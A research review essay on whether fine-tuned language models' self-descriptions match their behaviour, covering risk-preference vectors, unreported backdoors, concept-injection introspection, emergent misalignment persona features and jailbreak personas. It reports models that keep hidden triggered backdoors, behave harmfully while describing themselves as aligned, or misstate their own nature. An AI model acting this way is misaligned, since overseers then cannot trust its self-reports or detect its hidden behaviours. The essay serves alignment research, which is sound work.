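The researchers replied that effect sizes aren't comparable between the sets because each contains different questions, which was why they had compared profiles across layers. But they agreed that the evidence isn't conclusive and planned to try a task in which self-description is less similar to the trained behavior. Insecure code would be a good candidate, because writing a program and rating one's own code are much less alike than choosing a gamble and rating one's appetite for risk.

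### Does a single vector force a shared origin?

When training can change only one vector at one layer, any change in bets or self-ratings has to start there, so the experiment's design partly guarantees a common origin. The result is still informative, because the vector could have changed the bets without changing the self-ratings. But ordinary fine-tuning may link the two less closely than this result suggests.

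Even with rank 64, Wang and colleagues' single-layer adapter learned nearly one direction. An adapter on all layers is a fairer test, because it could change bets near the end of the network, after the computation behind self-ratings had diverged. For risk, it nevertheless changed self-descriptions about as much as a single-layer adapter did, and Bozoukov and colleagues found the same for insecure code. In the interim report, it changed them slightly more. The link between training on actions and self-description therefore doesn't depend on restricting the adapter to one vector.

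These results show that both outputs came from a common update, but not which layers of a large adapter produced each one. The all-layer adapter's failure on the city and function tasks suggests that training with more freedom can find solutions that work only in the trained format. In Atkinson and colleagues' models with inaccurate self-reports, choices and reports relied most on different layers. One vector can be enough to produce both outputs, but ordinary training may often work differently.

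### Salience without self-knowledge

A vector that makes the concept of caution more active in every context would also change self-ratings. The model would call itself cautious because caution was the most available concept, and it might describe anyone else the same way. An easy way to test this is to ask the fine-tuned model about other people and systems. The table shows what the two explanations predict for a model trained to take risks (all numbers are invented).

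| Whose risk tolerance the model rates | Before training | After, if risk is salient everywhere | After, if the change is specific to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | 35 | 80 | 80 |
| A typical investor's | 50 | 85 | 50 |
| Another AI model's | 35 | 80 | 35 |

If all three ratings rose, the result would still be ambiguous, because the model might judge others by its own leaning, as people often do. A better experiment would train one model to take the risky option when it chooses for itself and the safe option when it chooses for a client called Anna. Training that only made risk more salient in every prompt couldn't produce both behaviors. The researcher would then ask the model to rate itself and Anna, in prompts that contain no gambles. If the model rated itself 80 and Anna 20, it must have connected each leaning with the right person.

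The product-choice experiment by Atkinson and colleagues comes close to this, because a single salient concept can't explain accurate reports of 100 different sets of preferences. But the preferences belonged to characters, so the result may not apply to how a model describes its usual self.

### Backdoors that models don't report

If self-description follows from whatever fine-tuning adds, a model should also be able to report a backdoor. In the interim report, Gemma was trained to choose risky options when a trigger appeared in the prompt and safe ones otherwise. A single vector was enough to produce this behavior, even though it was added whether or not the trigger was present.

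They suspect that attention makes this possible. Attention compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier token, and copies more information from tokens whose keys match. Adding a vector v to the last token changes its query by W_Q v, where W_Q is the matrix that produces queries. Suppose a prompt contains the trigger and ten other tokens, all with a matching score of 0, so that each gets 1/11, or 9%, of the attention. If v raises the trigger's score to 4, the trigger's share becomes e⁴/(e⁴ + 10), or about 85%. The last token then copies mostly from the trigger, and the copied information may happen to push the model toward risk. Without the trigger, the changed query has no matching key. The backdoor stopped working when the researchers replaced the steered model's queries with the original model's at every layer, which supports this idea.

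But the models didn't reliably report the backdoor. The researchers asked ten questions about it, with the answer options in both orders. The original model and a control model trained with a trigger unrelated to its choices both claimed to have a backdoor more often than the models that had one. In a second version, closer to the 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues, training kept the model's normal behavior when the trigger was absent. The control model now claimed a backdoor less often, but the original model still claimed one as often as the backdoored models did.

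The Gemma researchers' possible explanations included luck and the size of the model. A reader pointed out that having a backdoor sounds unsafe, so a model trained to be safe without the trigger may have learned to deny having one. This could explain the result in the first version but not the second, in which the model never learned to be especially safe. The backdoored models also performed much worse on held-out choices in the second version, so they may have had only a weak backdoor to report.

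The attention hypothesis suggests another explanation. A question about backdoors doesn't contain the trigger, so the vector has nothing to match, and the model may have no internal state corresponding to "I take risks when I see this phrase". The same reader suggested putting the trigger in the question. If the hypothesis is right, that should raise the model's risk rating, but the model might still be unable to say why.

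Models can fail to report hidden behaviors even with an adapter designed to make them describe what fine-tuning taught them. Kutsyk and Zieliński tested such an adapter, trained by other researchers, on eight versions of Qwen3-14B, seven of which had a hidden behavior. Its report rate ranged from 0.00 to 1.00.

### Different vectors for different behaviors

Fine-tuning might also strengthen a general self-awareness feature, which would make a model better at reporting any of its habits. If so, vectors learned for different behaviors should have something in common. To check this, Bozoukov and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on risky choices and another on insecure code, extracted three kinds of vector from each, and compared them. The nine cosine similarities ranged from −0.27 to 0.19.

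If each vector has a part of length 1 for its own behavior and a shared awareness part of length a, the cosine between the two vectors is a²/(1 + a²). A cosine of 0.19 gives an a of about 0.48, so the shared part could still be almost half as long as the behavior-specific part. However, the two directly trained vectors had a cosine of −0.01, which rules out a shared part under these assumptions.

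The vectors also didn't work across behaviors; swapping them produced low scores. Bozoukov and colleagues give no score for the model without a vector, so even those low scores may not reflect any transfer.

They also removed from each vector its component along a vector for the other behavior, and the scores stayed at 0.92 or above for risk and 0.82 or above for code. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the removal could hardly have had much effect. Even when the cosine between the two vectors is 0.27, it leaves √(1 − 0.27²), or 96%, of the original vector's length.

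Together, these results make it unlikely that fine-tuning added or strengthened one general self-awareness feature. But they provide little evidence about whether the model already had a general mechanism for describing itself. If it did, training on either behavior could supply the content of its self-descriptions without changing the mechanism, so the mechanism wouldn't appear in the vectors.

### A learned way of talking about oneself

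Some of what aligned models learn seems specific to self-description, but it may contain little information about the individual model. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) studied disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI" in eight pairs of base and aligned models with up to 9 billion parameters. On prompts that invited self-reference, base models gave disclaimers in 12% of replies, while aligned models gave them in 36% without the chat template and 53% with it. The aligned models' weights were the same with and without the template, so part of what a model says about itself depends on the format of the prompt.

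In three of the aligned models, Maczan also found a direction that controlled the disclaimers. Adding it raised their rate from 54% to 77% on average, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 40%. Without the template, adding the direction raised the rate to at least its usual level with the template. The evidence is weaker for the Qwen model, where subtracting the direction lowered the rate by only 10 points, while a random vector of the same length lowered it by 25.

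Maczan didn't measure actions, so the direction may affect them too. But disclaimers are among the stock answers that can hide a change in disposition.

### Predicting one's own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) made an early argument for introspection in *Looking Inward*. They reasoned that a model with privileged access to itself should predict its own behavior better than another model can, even one trained on that behavior. They trained models to answer questions about their own replies to hypothetical prompts, such as what the second character would be, and then tested them on new kinds of prompt.

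Binder and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own answers correctly 48.5% of the time. GPT-4o, a stronger model trained on the same facts about Llama, predicted Llama's answers correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own answers correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. They then changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it on another model's answers. Where its answers had changed, GPT-4o predicted the new ones 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7% of the time, without any training on questions about the new behavior.

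Binder and colleagues propose an explanation for this result, which they call self-simulation, that would count against a separate mechanism. The model internally works out the answer it would give and then computes a property of that answer. Asked for the second character of its reply to "Near the summits of Mount", it might arrive at "Fuji" and then extract "u". Only the last step is specific to the question about itself, and the rest is the computation that produces its ordinary answer. If so, a change in the model's behavior would automatically change its prediction of that behavior.

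Self-simulation would also explain some of the failures. The 2024 models couldn't predict properties of long replies, such as the main character's name in a story, perhaps because they couldn't work out a whole story before answering. Their privileged access also didn't extend to sycophancy. GPT-4o predicted whether Llama would give in to a user slightly better than Llama did, at 76.5% compared with 74.5%.

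### Detecting an injected concept

Newer experiments test whether a model monitors its own internal state. In concept injection, a test that Lindsey introduced in 2025, researchers add a vector for a concept such as "bread" to the residual stream. They tell the model that they may have injected a thought and ask whether it detects one. Naming the concept may not require self-monitoring, because the vector already makes words like "bread" more likely. Detecting the injection seems harder, since the model has to recognize that its internal state doesn't fit the conversation.

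*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how Gemma3-27B detects injections. The aligned model detected about 39% of strong injections at layer 37 and never claimed to detect one when there was none. The base model claimed to detect something in about 40% of trials whether or not there was an injection, so it showed no real ability to detect them.

The aligned model's circuit has two stages. In the layers just after the injection, a very large number of features each respond weakly to particular kinds of disturbance. These "evidence carriers" suppress later-layer "gate" features, which otherwise push the model to answer "No". When the researchers reset the strongest gates to the values they have without an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The researchers say base models lack this circuit, although the most important gate also responded in them, but much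 more weakly.

They then tested OLMo-3.1-32B at several stages of its training, as well as versions they trained themselves with small adapters. The table shows how much more often each version claimed to detect something with an injection than without one.

| Version of OLMo | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | −11.5 |
| The developers' version after preference training (DPO) | +9.8 |
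| After supervised fine-tuning, then the researchers' DPO | +14.4 |
| Base model with DPO only | +8.4 |
| After supervised fine-tuning, then imitation of the preferred replies | −13.5 |
| After supervised fine-tuning, then DPO with preferred and rejected replies swapped | −21.8 |

Supervised fine-tuning on good replies wasn't enough to produce the ability to detect injections, but DPO produced it even without supervised fine-tuning. The researchers don't know why training on comparisons between better and worse replies has this effect. Post-training also seems to suppress the ability. In Gemma, removing the refusal direction raised detection of a weaker injection from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The researchers suspect that models learn to deny having thoughts as they learn to refuse.

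This is the best evidence that post-training can create a mechanism for answering a question about the model's own state. It is less clear that a model uses this mechanism to describe its habits. Asking a gambling model how much it likes risk is more like asking it to name an injected concept than asking it to detect an injection, and naming relied on largely different mechanisms in later layers. When the researchers reset the gates, the model's success rate at naming the concept, after being told there was one, fell only from 57.7% to 46.2%.

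Other results suggest that the detector provides very little information about what it has detected. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the test with 821 concepts in two much larger models. Qwen3-235B detected up to 53.9% of injections, depending on the layer, but never named more than 13.9% correctly. Of its wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". If the mechanism registers only that something is unusual, a model couldn't use it to tell whether it had become reckless or cautious.

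Lederman and Mahowald also asked Qwen whether *another* model had received an injection. At many layers, steering made Qwen answer yes as often as it did when asked about itself, so they focused on layers where the two rates differed. Even there, a strong injection at layer 30 led Qwen to claim 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It claimed to detect an injection more often than that, but steering also makes it agree to some false statements.

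### Which states can reach a verbal report?

A model could lack a separate mechanism for self-description and still be unable to report everything that affects its actions. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, examines this possibility, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers looked for directions that make the model more likely to say a particular word, now or later. For each layer ℓ they computed

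J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final/∂h_ℓ

which is the average effect of a small change at that layer on the final residual stream, over many positions and 1,000 texts. Multiplying J_ℓ by the unembedding matrix gives one direction for each word or word fragment in the vocabulary. The researchers call combinations of a few of these directions the J-space.

Only 6 to 7% of the variance of a typical concept vector lies in the J-space, but that part has most of the influence on what the model reports. In one test, the model picked an item from a category, such as sports, and then named it. Replacing the J-space part of that item's vector with the J-space part of another item's vector brought the new item into the top five answers in 59% of trials. Replacing the rest of the vector, at the same strength, did so in only 5%.

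The same information can also affect behavior without going through the J-space. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped the J-space directions for "Spanish" and "French".

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
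| Say whether the passage changes language partway through (it does) | Yes | Yes |

The model depended on the J-space to report the language and reason about it, but not to write in Spanish. The J-space is therefore needed for flexible uses of information rather than automatic ones, and self-description is only one of the flexible uses. Choosing can be another, as in a simple game where the model had to repeat its last choice or switch depending on the result. Swapping "repeat" and "switch" in the J-space reversed its choice.

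If this picture is right, a bet that the model reasons about would share a pathway with its self-rating, but a heavily practiced bet might not. Narrow fine-tuning could turn a choice into a habit that the model can no longer describe. However, the researchers didn't test dispositions acquired through fine-tuning. The connection between the J-space and reports is also partly built in, because they chose the directions for their effect on words. This criticism applies less to the finding that fluent writing doesn't need those directions.

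The researchers also compared Sonnet 4.5 with its base model and found signs that post-training had added information about the assistant itself. They asked the aligned model to choose between pairs of outcomes, then started its reply with the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the aligned model's J-space, much more than in the base model's. Yet in 88% of cases the aligned model went on to argue for the rejected option without mentioning its objection, even though the objection was in a form it could have put into words.

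## Do the features behind emergent misalignment also change how a model describes itself?

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it harmful in unrelated conversations. Betley and colleagues discovered this effect, called emergent misalignment, in 2025 by training GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect in GPT-4o trained to give incorrect advice about car maintenance. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, the model first suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

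Car maintenance has little in common with bank robbery, so the training probably changed something more general than what the model says about cars. If the training changed the kind of character the model plays, the model might also describe itself differently.

### The toxic persona latent

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, a different group from the one that studied gambling vectors in Gemma 3, wanted to find what the bad advice had changed. They trained a sparse autoencoder on text from GPT-4o's pre-training data because they expected the concepts behind the harmful behavior to have formed before the model became an assistant. This method can find existing features that fine-tuning made more active, but not features that fine-tuning created.

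The researchers ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 test prompts and ranked the autoencoder's 2.1 million latents by how much their average activation rose after fine-tuning. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 and kept the ten that were most effective at producing harmful answers without making more than 10% of answers incoherent.

The strongest was the latent ranked tenth, called the "toxic persona" latent. In pre-training text, it activates most strongly on quotes from morally questionable characters. In chat data, it activates on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, especially those that have the model adopt a persona. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their harmful answers.

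The toxic persona latent made GPT-4o recommend more illegal actions without increasing its factual errors, but a latent for sarcasm and satire did increase those errors. A model's "misaligned persona" may therefore be a mixture of several features, and each could affect self-description differently.

The toxic persona latent also became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model's misalignment score was still zero. For insecure code, mild misalignment appeared when 75% of the examples were bad. Researchers could ask these partly corrupted models to rate themselves. If their self-ratings worsened before they gave harmful answers, that would suggest self-description is more sensitive to the latent than action is. If both changed at 75%, the result would be harder to interpret, because both might change only when the latent is more active.

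### Other characters in the model's reasoning

The misalignment score covers some questions that are close to self-description. About a third of the 44 prompts are about the model's opinions or what it would do with power, such as "What are your political beliefs?", and most of the others are requests for advice or help. The score combines both kinds of prompt, so it can't show whether steering changed the answers to each equally. It also misses some relevant answers, because the researchers counted an answer as misaligned only if it was malicious or promoted something illegal or unethical. An answer in which the model merely said it wanted more power would not count.

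The models' written reasoning provides more direct evidence. Wang and colleagues also trained the reasoning model o3-mini to write insecure code or give bad advice using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own answers instead of giving it examples to imitate. Before this training, o3-mini often referred to its role as ChatGPT in its reasoning. Afterward, it sometimes described itself as taking on a "bad boy" persona. Other models mentioned an "edgy persona", "AntiGPT" or "DAN", a character from a well-known jailbreak. Models rewarded for bad advice mentioned such personas on substantially more prompts than models rewarded for good advice.

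These remarks suggest that a change in action can come with a change in the character the model says it is playing. But the training examples in the gambling experiment contained only choices, whereas reinforcement learning strengthens both a rewarded answer and the reasoning that leads to it. If o3-mini happened to write "I'll be the bad boy" before some of its rewarded answers, training could have taught it that sentence directly. A better test would be to ask the model about itself in a separate conversation, without letting it reason first.

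### Amplified villains and a weaker assistant

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for similar features in two Gemma models, a Llama and a Qwen. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and another on good advice from the same field. They then measured each feature's shift by subtracting its average activation in the copy trained on good advice from its average in the copy trained on harmful advice. This removes changes that come from the field alone.

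Most of the features that shifted a lot had no clear connection to alignment. Among those that did, fine-tuning on bad advice strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay in all four models. It weakened features for refusal, empathetic language and the assistant's identity.

Vetter and colleagues steered the models with 126 of the shifted features, 25 of which caused emergent misalignment. The strongest was a feature in Gemma 3 27B that activates on requests for an uncensored or evil assistant. Steering with it made 62% of the model's answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. In the other models, the strongest features made between 16% and 35% of answers misaligned. Random features from the same lists almost never caused emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) similarly reports that a steering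 vector built from a narrow task can cause broad misalignment.

When steered, Gemma 3 called itself a "harmful assistant" while proposing cruel plans. One feature direction therefore changed both its proposals and its self-description in at least some answers. The researchers didn't measure how often this happened. The feature also responds to requests to play an evil assistant, so steering with it may have much the same effect as such a request. A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice may describe itself through different features.

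Stock answers can hide a change in a model's disposition. If fine-tuning weakens the assistant-identity features, which lead a model to speak as the usual assistant, it may also weaken those answers.

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, p is the strength of a harmful persona and q is the strength of the assistant identity. The log-odds that the model calls itself harmful are p − q, and the log-odds that it gives harmful advice are 2p − 3. The original model has p = 0 and q = 3.

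| Change | Calls itself harmful | Gives harmful advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% |
| Raise p to 2 | 27% | 73% |
| Lower q to 1 | 27% | 5% |
| Do both | 73% | 73% |

In the second row, the model usually gives harmful advice but still usually calls itself harmless. The two outputs match in the last row only because training changed both features.

Features related to a model's identity as an assistant may also affect its advice. When Vetter and colleagues strengthened a Llama feature labeled "Assistant role-claims", misaligned answers after the medical training fell from 22.9% to 1.7%. If this feature also controls what the model says it is, it would be a good candidate for a shared pathway. However, strengthening a Gemma 2 feature for polite expressions of uncertainty worked about as well, reducing misaligned answers from 27.5% to 1.3%. Both features may just make the model write more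 like a careful assistant, regardless of what it says it is.

The training format seems to matter too. Vetter and colleagues found that web pages about villains and domination activated many of the harmful features, but fine-tuning on these pages didn't reliably cause coherent misalignment. When another model rewrote the same material as questions with assistant-style answers, fine-tuning on it produced up to 10.4% misaligned answers. They suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the assistant role. That could make the persona relevant when someone asks the model about "you". But fine-tuning on the web pages also made the models much less coherent, which may be a simpler explanation for the weaker effect.

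### Asking misaligned models about themselves

In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) directly measured both how models described themselves and how they acted. They started with three sizes of GPT-4.1, all already aligned assistants. They trained one copy of each on 800 wrong trivia answers and another on 6,000 pieces of insecure code. They then tried to realign the copies by training them on correct answers or secure code.

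To measure action, the researchers gave each model 320 prompts likely to provoke harmful answers, such as requests for insults or advice on crime. To measure self-description, they asked the model to place itself on six pairs of traits, such as good or evil and honest or dishonest. In some formats, the model chose a word or gave a rating. In another, they told it that harmless agents answer in French and harmful agents in German, then asked an unrelated question and treated the language of its answer as its self-description.

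On a scale from 0 (harmless or aligned) to 1 (harmful or misaligned), the original models averaged 0.07 for harmful answers and 0.04 for self-assessment. The table shows the scores after each round of training.

| Training data and model | Harmfulness after bad training | Self-assessment after bad training | Harmfulness after repair | Self-assessment after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, full GPT-4.1 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
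| Trivia, mini | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Trivia, nano | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Code, full GPT-4.1 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Code, mini | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Code, nano | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

Self-assessment scores rose in every model after the bad training, although no training example involved self-rating. Across all 15 versions, harmfulness and self-assessment had a rank correlation of 0.79. Part of that comes from the original models, which scored near zero on both; using the averages for the 12 fine-tuned versions alone, it is about 0.67. Among the three models trained on insecure code, though, the most harmful one, mini, had the lowest self-assessment score.

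Trivia training had a much larger effect on self-description than code training. In hypothetical scenarios with an aligned and a misaligned option, the trivia models chose the misaligned one 90% of the time and the code models 23%. Vaugrante and colleagues suspect trivia training had the larger effect because it made the models more misaligned. They also note that the code models often gave random or irrelevant answers, such as code.

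But the trivia models had also learned to answer short questions incorrectly. The original GPT-4.1 calls itself harmless, so a model that tends to give wrong answers might say "harmful" without any change in how it represents itself. Training on correct answers would then reverse the self-description too. The differences between formats fit this explanation, since the trivia models' ratings of their own harmfulness were high when they chose between two words and lowest when they gave a number.

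The same pattern appears in a questionnaire about moral values. On its scale for care versus harm, where −0.5 is the side the original models favored and 0.5 is the opposite, the original models averaged −0.43, the trivia models 0.15, and the code models −0.37. The code models endorsed care almost as strongly as the original models did, even though they gave more harmful answers.

Training on insecure code doesn't teach a model to give wrong answers to questions, so the code models avoid this problem. But if training only made a model's answers more random, its self-assessment would still rise from near zero. This is because the researchers scored ambiguous answers to some of the questions as 0.5, and random choices between two words also average 0.5. The full GPT-4.1 code model averaged 0.51, about what random answers would give. It scored 0.66 on good versus evil, however, so randomness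 alone probably doesn't explain everything.

Two controls would help. One is to ask factual questions in the same format, such as whether Paris is in France or Germany. A model that has only learned to answer incorrectly would choose Germany, and one that answers at random would choose it about half the time. The other is to ask about a different AI model, as in the earlier test of whether risk had become salient everywhere.

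The repaired models show the largest gaps between self-assessment and harmfulness. In the nano trivia model, the second round of training reversed about 90% of the rise in self-assessment but only 20% of the rise in harmfulness. This looks like evidence for separate pathways, but the scoring could account for part of the gap. The harmfulness score uses only the worst of ten answers to each harmful prompt. If a model gives a harmful answer half the time, at least one of its ten answers will almost certainly be harmful. If repair reduces the rate to 10%, the chance is still 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The self-assessment score is an average, so it would show more of the improvement. Averaging all ten answers to each prompt would make the scores easier to compare.

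### One character that acts and talks

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, propose an explanation that would connect these results. In pre-training, a language model learns to imitate many characters, including real people, fictional villains and AI systems. Post-training refines one of these characters, which they call the Assistant. Further training that rewards a reply makes the Assistant more like a character who would give that reply.

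This could lead to emergent misalignment. For example, suppose the model starts with a 99% weight on a careful assistant and 1% on a malicious one. The careful assistant would write a certain piece of insecure code 1% of the time, and the malicious one 50% of the time. If training updated these weights by Bayes' rule, one example of that code would raise the malicious assistant's weight to 0.005/(0.0099 + 0.005), or 34%, and a second would raise it to 96%. Training doesn't explicitly apply Bayes' rule, but it could have a similar effect.

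This reasoning also fits a result called inoculation prompting. If the user explicitly asks for insecure code in each training example, the trained model doesn't become broadly misaligned. Both assistants would write the code when asked, so the examples are weak evidence of which one is writing.

If training changes the character, it should change both what the character says about itself and what it does. The model's self-description could then match its actions even if the model had no access to its internal states. A novelist can write a villain who poisons a rival and later boasts of being ruthless, and the boast is accurate because the same idea of the character produced both scenes. The persona would be a shared feature in the sense used earlier, and the model would not need a separate mechanism to describe itself.

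The account also explains why a model can describe itself inaccurately. Marks and colleagues mention a Claude model that, while running a vending-machine business, told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. A human shopkeeper could do this, but the model couldn't. The same process could therefore lead a model to describe its character's cruelty accurately but also to make false claims about what it is wearing.

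A model's self-description may not match its behavior on traits either, because some characters lie. An openly cruel character would call itself harmful, but a manipulative one might claim to be harmless, as some misaligned models do. This makes the persona account hard to test after the fact, since either answer fits some character. Researchers would need to identify the character before asking it to describe itself.

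The latents found by Wang and colleagues could be used to do this. Obviously bad advice tended to activate latents for sarcasm, while subtly bad advice tended to activate one for understatement and caused slightly more misalignment. If the latents reflect the character, models trained on subtly bad advice should understate their harmfulness and rate themselves as less harmful than the other models do, despite behaving slightly worse. If self-ratings instead follow the amount of harmful behavior, these models should rate themselves as more harmful.

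### Steering a persona and asking it about itself

The steering studies by Wang and colleagues and Vetter and colleagues scored harmful answers but didn't measure self-description separately. Vaugrante and colleagues measured both but didn't examine or change the models' internals. Steering a persona latent and measuring both harmful answers and self-description would test whether the latent affects both.

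A researcher could adapt the removal test proposed earlier for the gambling model by replacing the risk latents with a persona latent and the bets with choices between a harmful and a harmless action. The test would also need the control questions about another AI model, and a steering strength low enough that the model still answers factual questions correctly.

Using two latents would make the test stricter. The toxic persona latent increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while the latent for sarcasm and satire increased factual errors. The six self-assessment scales include separate ones for harmfulness and dishonesty. If self-description depends on these latents in the same way as action, the toxic persona latent should mainly raise the model's harmfulness rating, and the sarcasm latent should have a larger effect on its dishonesty rating. If the latents only made the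 model more likely to say bad things about itself in general, either one would raise both ratings.

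## When do self-description and behavior come apart after fine-tuning?

When Vaugrante and colleagues made GPT-4.1 models harmful, the models also rated themselves as more harmful, as one would expect if a single persona produced both the behavior and the self-ratings. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) checked whether this holds for other kinds of harmful training. Half of the models they trained gave harmful answers but identified as aligned.

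### Harmful models that identify as aligned

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct, an open aligned model, on six datasets of harmful advice or code. To measure behavior, they asked each model 350 questions on subjects such as stereotypes and dangerous advice, repeating each question ten times. Another model rated how harmful the answers were.

The researchers measured self-description by showing a model descriptions of two AI systems and asking which one it resembled more. In one example, the aligned system is cautious and challenges stereotypes, while the misaligned one considers gender equality unnecessary. They gave each model 150 such choices and later repeated the test with Llama 3.1 70B.

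| Training data | Questions with at least one harmful answer in ten (Qwen) | Chose the misaligned AI (Qwen) | Chose the misaligned AI (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 87–93% | 96–100% | 95% |
| Extreme sports advice | 87–93% | 96–100% | 81% |
| Bad medical advice | 87–93% | 96–100% | 76% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% | 1% |
| Bad security advice | 97% | 0% | 10% |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | 0% | 14% |

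Weckauff and colleagues call the finance, sports and medical models "coherent-persona" models because their self-description matches their harmful behavior. They call the code, security and legal models, whose self-description doesn't match their behavior, "inverted-persona" models. The amount of harm can't explain the difference, since the security model gave harmful answers to more questions than any coherent-persona model did.

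In another test, the researchers showed each model one of its own answers next to a substitute and asked which it would be more likely to produce. The finance model picked its own harmful answers 99% of the time, compared with 14% for the code model. The code model picked its own harmless answers 97% of the time.

A model could get these scores on the test, which the researchers call output recognition, without recognizing anything. Of the model's own answer and its substitute, one was always harmful and the other harmless. A model that preferred harmless text would pick all of its own harmless answers and none of its harmful ones, which is close to what the code model did. So the test may largely repeat the earlier question about which kind of AI the model identifies with. Pairing a harmful answer with an equally harmful one from a different model would test recognition better.

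### A less clean split

The models also rated themselves from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned), using the four question formats from the GPT-4.1 study. The original Qwen model scored 0.04. The code, security and legal models scored between 0.28 and 0.41, even though they chose the aligned description every time. The medical and sports models scored lower than the finance model despite being about as harmful. On this measure, the six models look less like two separate groups.

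The ratings also make the two studies easier to reconcile. The Qwen ratings are not very different from the self-assessment scores of GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code, which ranged from 0.28 to 0.51. The sharp split comes from the test in which models choose between two descriptions, and the GPT-4.1 study didn't include that test.

Majority voting may have exaggerated that split, because it can make two models with fairly moderate tendencies look like complete opposites. Each model made each of the 150 choices ten times, and the researchers report the majority choice. A model that picked the misaligned AI in 20% of individual runs would pick it in a majority of the ten runs (at least six) for fewer than 1% of the choices, while a model that picked it in 80% of runs would do so for about 97%.

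As in the GPT-4.1 study, worst-of-ten scoring exaggerates harmfulness. If every question is equally risky, the code model's 65% could reflect only a 10% chance of harm per answer. A model that behaved well nine times out of ten could reasonably describe itself as resembling an aligned AI. This argument is weaker for the security model, whose 97% would require about a 30% chance of harm per answer.

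The two groups did not differ notably in a test where each model predicted, before answering a question, how harmful a judge would find its answer. All six models predicted too much harm for answers that turned out harmless and too little for harmful ones. Their predictions improved only a little when they saw the answer first. If the security model knew less about its own behavior than the finance model, its predictions should have been worse. The groups may therefore differ more in which AI they identify with than in how well they can judge their own answers, although all the predictions may have been too poor to reveal a difference.

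In a preliminary analysis of the models' activations, Weckauff and colleagues computed a direction for harmful behavior at every eighth layer by subtracting the average activation during harmless answers from the average during harmful ones. They computed a second direction the same way, using the models' ratings of themselves as aligned or misaligned. The two directions were nearly perpendicular, which they take as a sign that the models encode harmful behavior and self-assessment independently.

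But the directions were nearly perpendicular in every model, including the finance model, whose self-description closely matched its behavior. So the angle between them can't explain on its own why only some models describe themselves accurately. A low cosine similarity also doesn't rule out a shared pathway.

The medical model's harmful-behavior direction had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 with those of the legal and security models, even though those two models identified with the opposite kind of AI. Some similarity would be expected anyway, because all the models came from the same original and answered the same questions. Still, their harmful behavior seems to have a similar internal basis, so the split between self-description and behavior may come from how training affected self-description.

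### Personality questionnaires

Self-description can also be a poor guide to behavior after ordinary post-training. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave personality questionnaires to six base models and their instruction-tuned versions. The questionnaires covered the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and self-regulation, the ability to control one's behavior and pursue goals.

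The instruction-tuned models described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic than the base models did. Their answers also varied less from one run to the next. The paper reports this decrease as 40 to 45% in one place and 60 to 66% in another, but it was significant for five of the six traits. The traits were also related to each other more as they are in people. For example, models that reported more conscientiousness also reported more self-regulation.

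Han and colleagues then gave 12 instruction-tuned models tasks adapted from psychology. In one task, the model decided how many cards to turn over when some cards earned points and others lost them. In another, it answered a moral dilemma, then saw the same dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion. Only about 24% of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% matched the direction psychologists find in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

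In the same study, a persona prompt telling a model to be agreeable greatly increased its self-reported agreeableness but had little or no consistent effect on how often it gave in to users. In one analysis, an increase of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the model had received the persona prompt by about 52, while the same increase in giving in to users multiplied those odds by 1.03. Prompts for greater self-regulation similarly changed self-reports without reliably changing risk-taking.

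The researchers tested behavior only in instruction-tuned models, not in the same models before tuning, so these results don't show that instruction tuning created the gap. The persona prompts show that an instruction can change self-description while hardly affecting behavior on a task. But the prompts changed the context and not the weights, and fine-tuning might have a different effect.

Weak correlations can also arise when self-description and behavior do have a common cause. Suppose a model's self-report and its action each equal the same disposition plus independent noise with a variance of 1. If the disposition has variance V across the runs being compared, the correlation between report and action is

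r = V/(V + 1)

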